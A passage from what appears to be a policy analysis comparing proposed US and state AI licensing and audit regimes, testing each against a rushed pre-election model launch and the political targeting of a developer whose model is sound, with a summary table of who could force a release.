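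He also expects private assessors to give the public better information. During the Fable shutdown, outsiders had to choose between evidence the government wouldn't disclose and a rebuttal from a company with an obvious interest. A qualified third party could have told them which account was closer to the truth.

Wilf-Townsend warns that assessors may please the companies that pay them, as Gujarat's auditors did under the old rules, and that a weak assessor's approval can make a dangerous developer look safe. He adds that longer licences increase independence but reduce public control, and concedes that a badly designed private system could easily be worse than a well-designed public agency.

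The FRONTIER Act would provide some of this buffer. It lists grounds on which the Under Secretary must revoke a licence, and general administrative law usually requires notice first. But some of the grounds are loose. The Under Secretary could find, for example, that new technology had made an organization's methods obsolete, which might be true of almost any organization in AI within a year.

The bill also protects assessors unevenly. If a model caused a catastrophe, the victims could sue its assessor only for wilful misconduct, but the assessor would have no such protection if a developer sued over sales lost because of a harsh report. An assessor worried about lawsuits would therefore have more reason to be lenient than strict.

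### A refusal two months before an election

Suppose a leading developer wants to launch a popular model 60 days before an election. The developer's safety protocol relies on a filter that testers can bypass, and the president wants the launch to go ahead.

If Congress had created the Blumenthal–Hawley body as a five-member commission, three members might have voted to refuse. The president could very probably dismiss all three and leave the decision to the other two. A strict quorum rule would keep the refusal in force until the Senate confirmed new members, probably after the election. With or without that rule, the public would hear about the dismissals, because the dismissed members would have strong reasons to speak.

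The other designs don't require an official to approve the protocol, so the most a reviewer can do is issue a bad report. This makes the president's task easier, because the developer can release the model unless someone acts to stop it. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the US institute could tell the developer that the filter was weak, but the administration could keep the finding private unless Congress had required publication. Under the Great American AI Act draft, an auditor could recommend a better filter, but the developer could decline to install it.

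The FRONTIER Act would make a bad report harder to hide. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it, and that deadline would fall a month before the election. The duty falls on the developer, so the president couldn't suspend it by instructing a department. But the developer could redact too much. If a state attorney general complained, the Under Secretary would have another 30 days to rule, which could take the dispute to election day.

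States could sue a developer that published nothing. But if the federal Attorney General brought a case over the same violation, the states' case would have to pause until the federal one ended. An Attorney General friendly to the developer could therefore protect it by suing it and proceeding slowly.

The verification organization might also conclude that the risk was imminent. The Commerce Secretary could then do nothing. If the Secretary had already issued a provisional order on the day of the report, the Secretary would have to publish a written determination to lift it early, but would only have to notify four congressional committees if it expired after 45 days. In that case, the model would return 15 days before the election, and voters might never learn why.

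Anthropic's draft would give the president a similarly easy way out, because the Commerce Department could decide not to go to court. But if a judge had already blocked the release, the department would have to ask the judge to lift the order. The president can't dismiss the judge, who could ask what had changed.

The outcome under Amodei's plan would depend on which official could block a model. If the Commerce Secretary had that power, the president could tell the Secretary not to use it. Evaluators embedded in the company would probably know about the weak filter before the launch, but they could warn the public only if their contracts or the law allowed it.

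The president has no authority over an Illinois auditor or the Connecticut officials who choose verification organizations. But neither state could stop the launch, because the developer could accept a critical audit in Illinois and stay out of the pilot in Connecticut.

The table assumes that the president can dismiss any federal official involved. Freedman and Wilf-Townsend describe principles rather than complete statutes, so their rows assume that an agency head holds the final decision.

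| Design | Who could secure the release | Step | Speed | Would the public know? | What the developer could lobby for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley body | President | Dismiss the majority | Days, or months with a strict quorum | Yes | Dismissals, or friendly replacements |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Developer | Release despite the institute's finding | At once | Probably not | Silence from the institute |
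| Great American AI Act draft | Developer | Reject the auditor's advice | At once | Perhaps, through safety reports | Lenient licensing of auditors |
| FRONTIER Act: bad report | Developer | Reject the recommended correction | At once | Yes, within 30 days, with redactions | Approval of its redactions |
| FRONTIER Act: emergency order | Commerce Secretary | Lift the order or let it expire | A day, or up to 45 days | Yes if lifted, perhaps not if it expires | A quiet expiry |
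| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department, or a judge after a ruling | Decline to sue, or ask the judge to lift the order | At once, or probably weeks | Probably only if there is a court case | A decision not to sue |
| Amodei's plan | Official with the blocking power | Decline to use it | A day | Depends on what evaluators may publish | Restraint from that official |
| Illinois audits | Developer | Release despite the audit | At once | Depends on what the state discloses | A federal law overriding the state's |
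| Connecticut pilot | Developer | Release without verification | At once | Perhaps not | Easier state standards |
| Freedman's division | Agency head | Accept the measured risk | Days | Yes, if the findings are public | A higher limit on acceptable risk |
| Wilf-Townsend's buffer | Agency head | Overrule the private assessor | Days | Probably | An override, or a new assessor |

Only the Blumenthal–Hawley body would force the president to do something conspicuous to get the model released. Separating measurement from decision might at least let voters know that their president had accepted a known risk. That would be a real improvement on what happened in June 2026, and Freedman would regard such an open decision as legitimate.

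### A sound protocol from a disfavoured developer

Now suppose the protocol is sound, but the developer has criticised the president, and officials want to keep its model off the market. They would not need to take the conspicuous step that an approval system requires in the election case. A commission could keep the model off the market by asking for more tests and never holding a vote. A rule requiring four votes out of five for approval would make blocking the model easier, because two hostile members would be enough.

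The AI Security and Innovation Act would give officials no new way to punish the company, but they could use export controls again. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders, and a developer could sue over any other action taken on that ground. But this limit might not apply to an official who gave a different reason, such as the "diversion risks" that Lutnick cited in June.

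The emergency orders could also be used as punishment. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and without warning if the risk seemed too urgent to wait. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the Secretary would choose the officer who held it. Until a final order replaced the provisional one, courts could review it only on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. A complaint that the Secretary was punishing criticism by misusing a valid power might not qualify.

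Such an order could last 45 days, more than twice as long as the Fable shutdown. The Secretary couldn't repeat it without materially different facts, and a final order would need a written finding, which a judge could set aside if it was arbitrary. These limits would probably stop a long campaign against a sound model, but a developer might still lose its lead in 45 days.

Officials could also act against the verification organization that assesses the developer. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments at any time or revoke the organization's licence. A developer that then failed to hire a replacement could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. If there were few other licensed organizations, they might hesitate to take on a client whose last assessor had lost its licence.

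Anthropic's draft would protect the developer best, since the developer's model would stay on sale until the government had persuaded a judge. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule after June, but a smaller company would benefit from it too. The drawback is a delay when a model really is dangerous, although judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency. The draft would also have to expressly rule out export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* says the draft would make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, but the June letter came from that department.

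Under Amodei's plan, an official could punish a developer less visibly by blocking the training of a new model. No customer would have seen the model, so few people would notice or complain. Embedded evaluators would help if they could testify that the training was safe. The state laws give a president no comparable power, though a hostile state official might make the rules harder to satisfy.

Independent measurement is more useful here than in the election case, because a developer could show a judge a favourable assessment, while an unfavourable one may not help anyone stop a release that the president wants. The objection that an administration can ignore a measurement is therefore strongest when the administration is lenient.

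A deadline for the approver would not solve both cases. If protocols were approved automatically once the deadline passed, a president's ally would benefit whenever the approver was short of members or staff, and if they were refused automatically, a critic would suffer from the same shortage. A statute could instead send overdue decisions to a court, but a judge would then have to decide whether a technical protocol was good enough.
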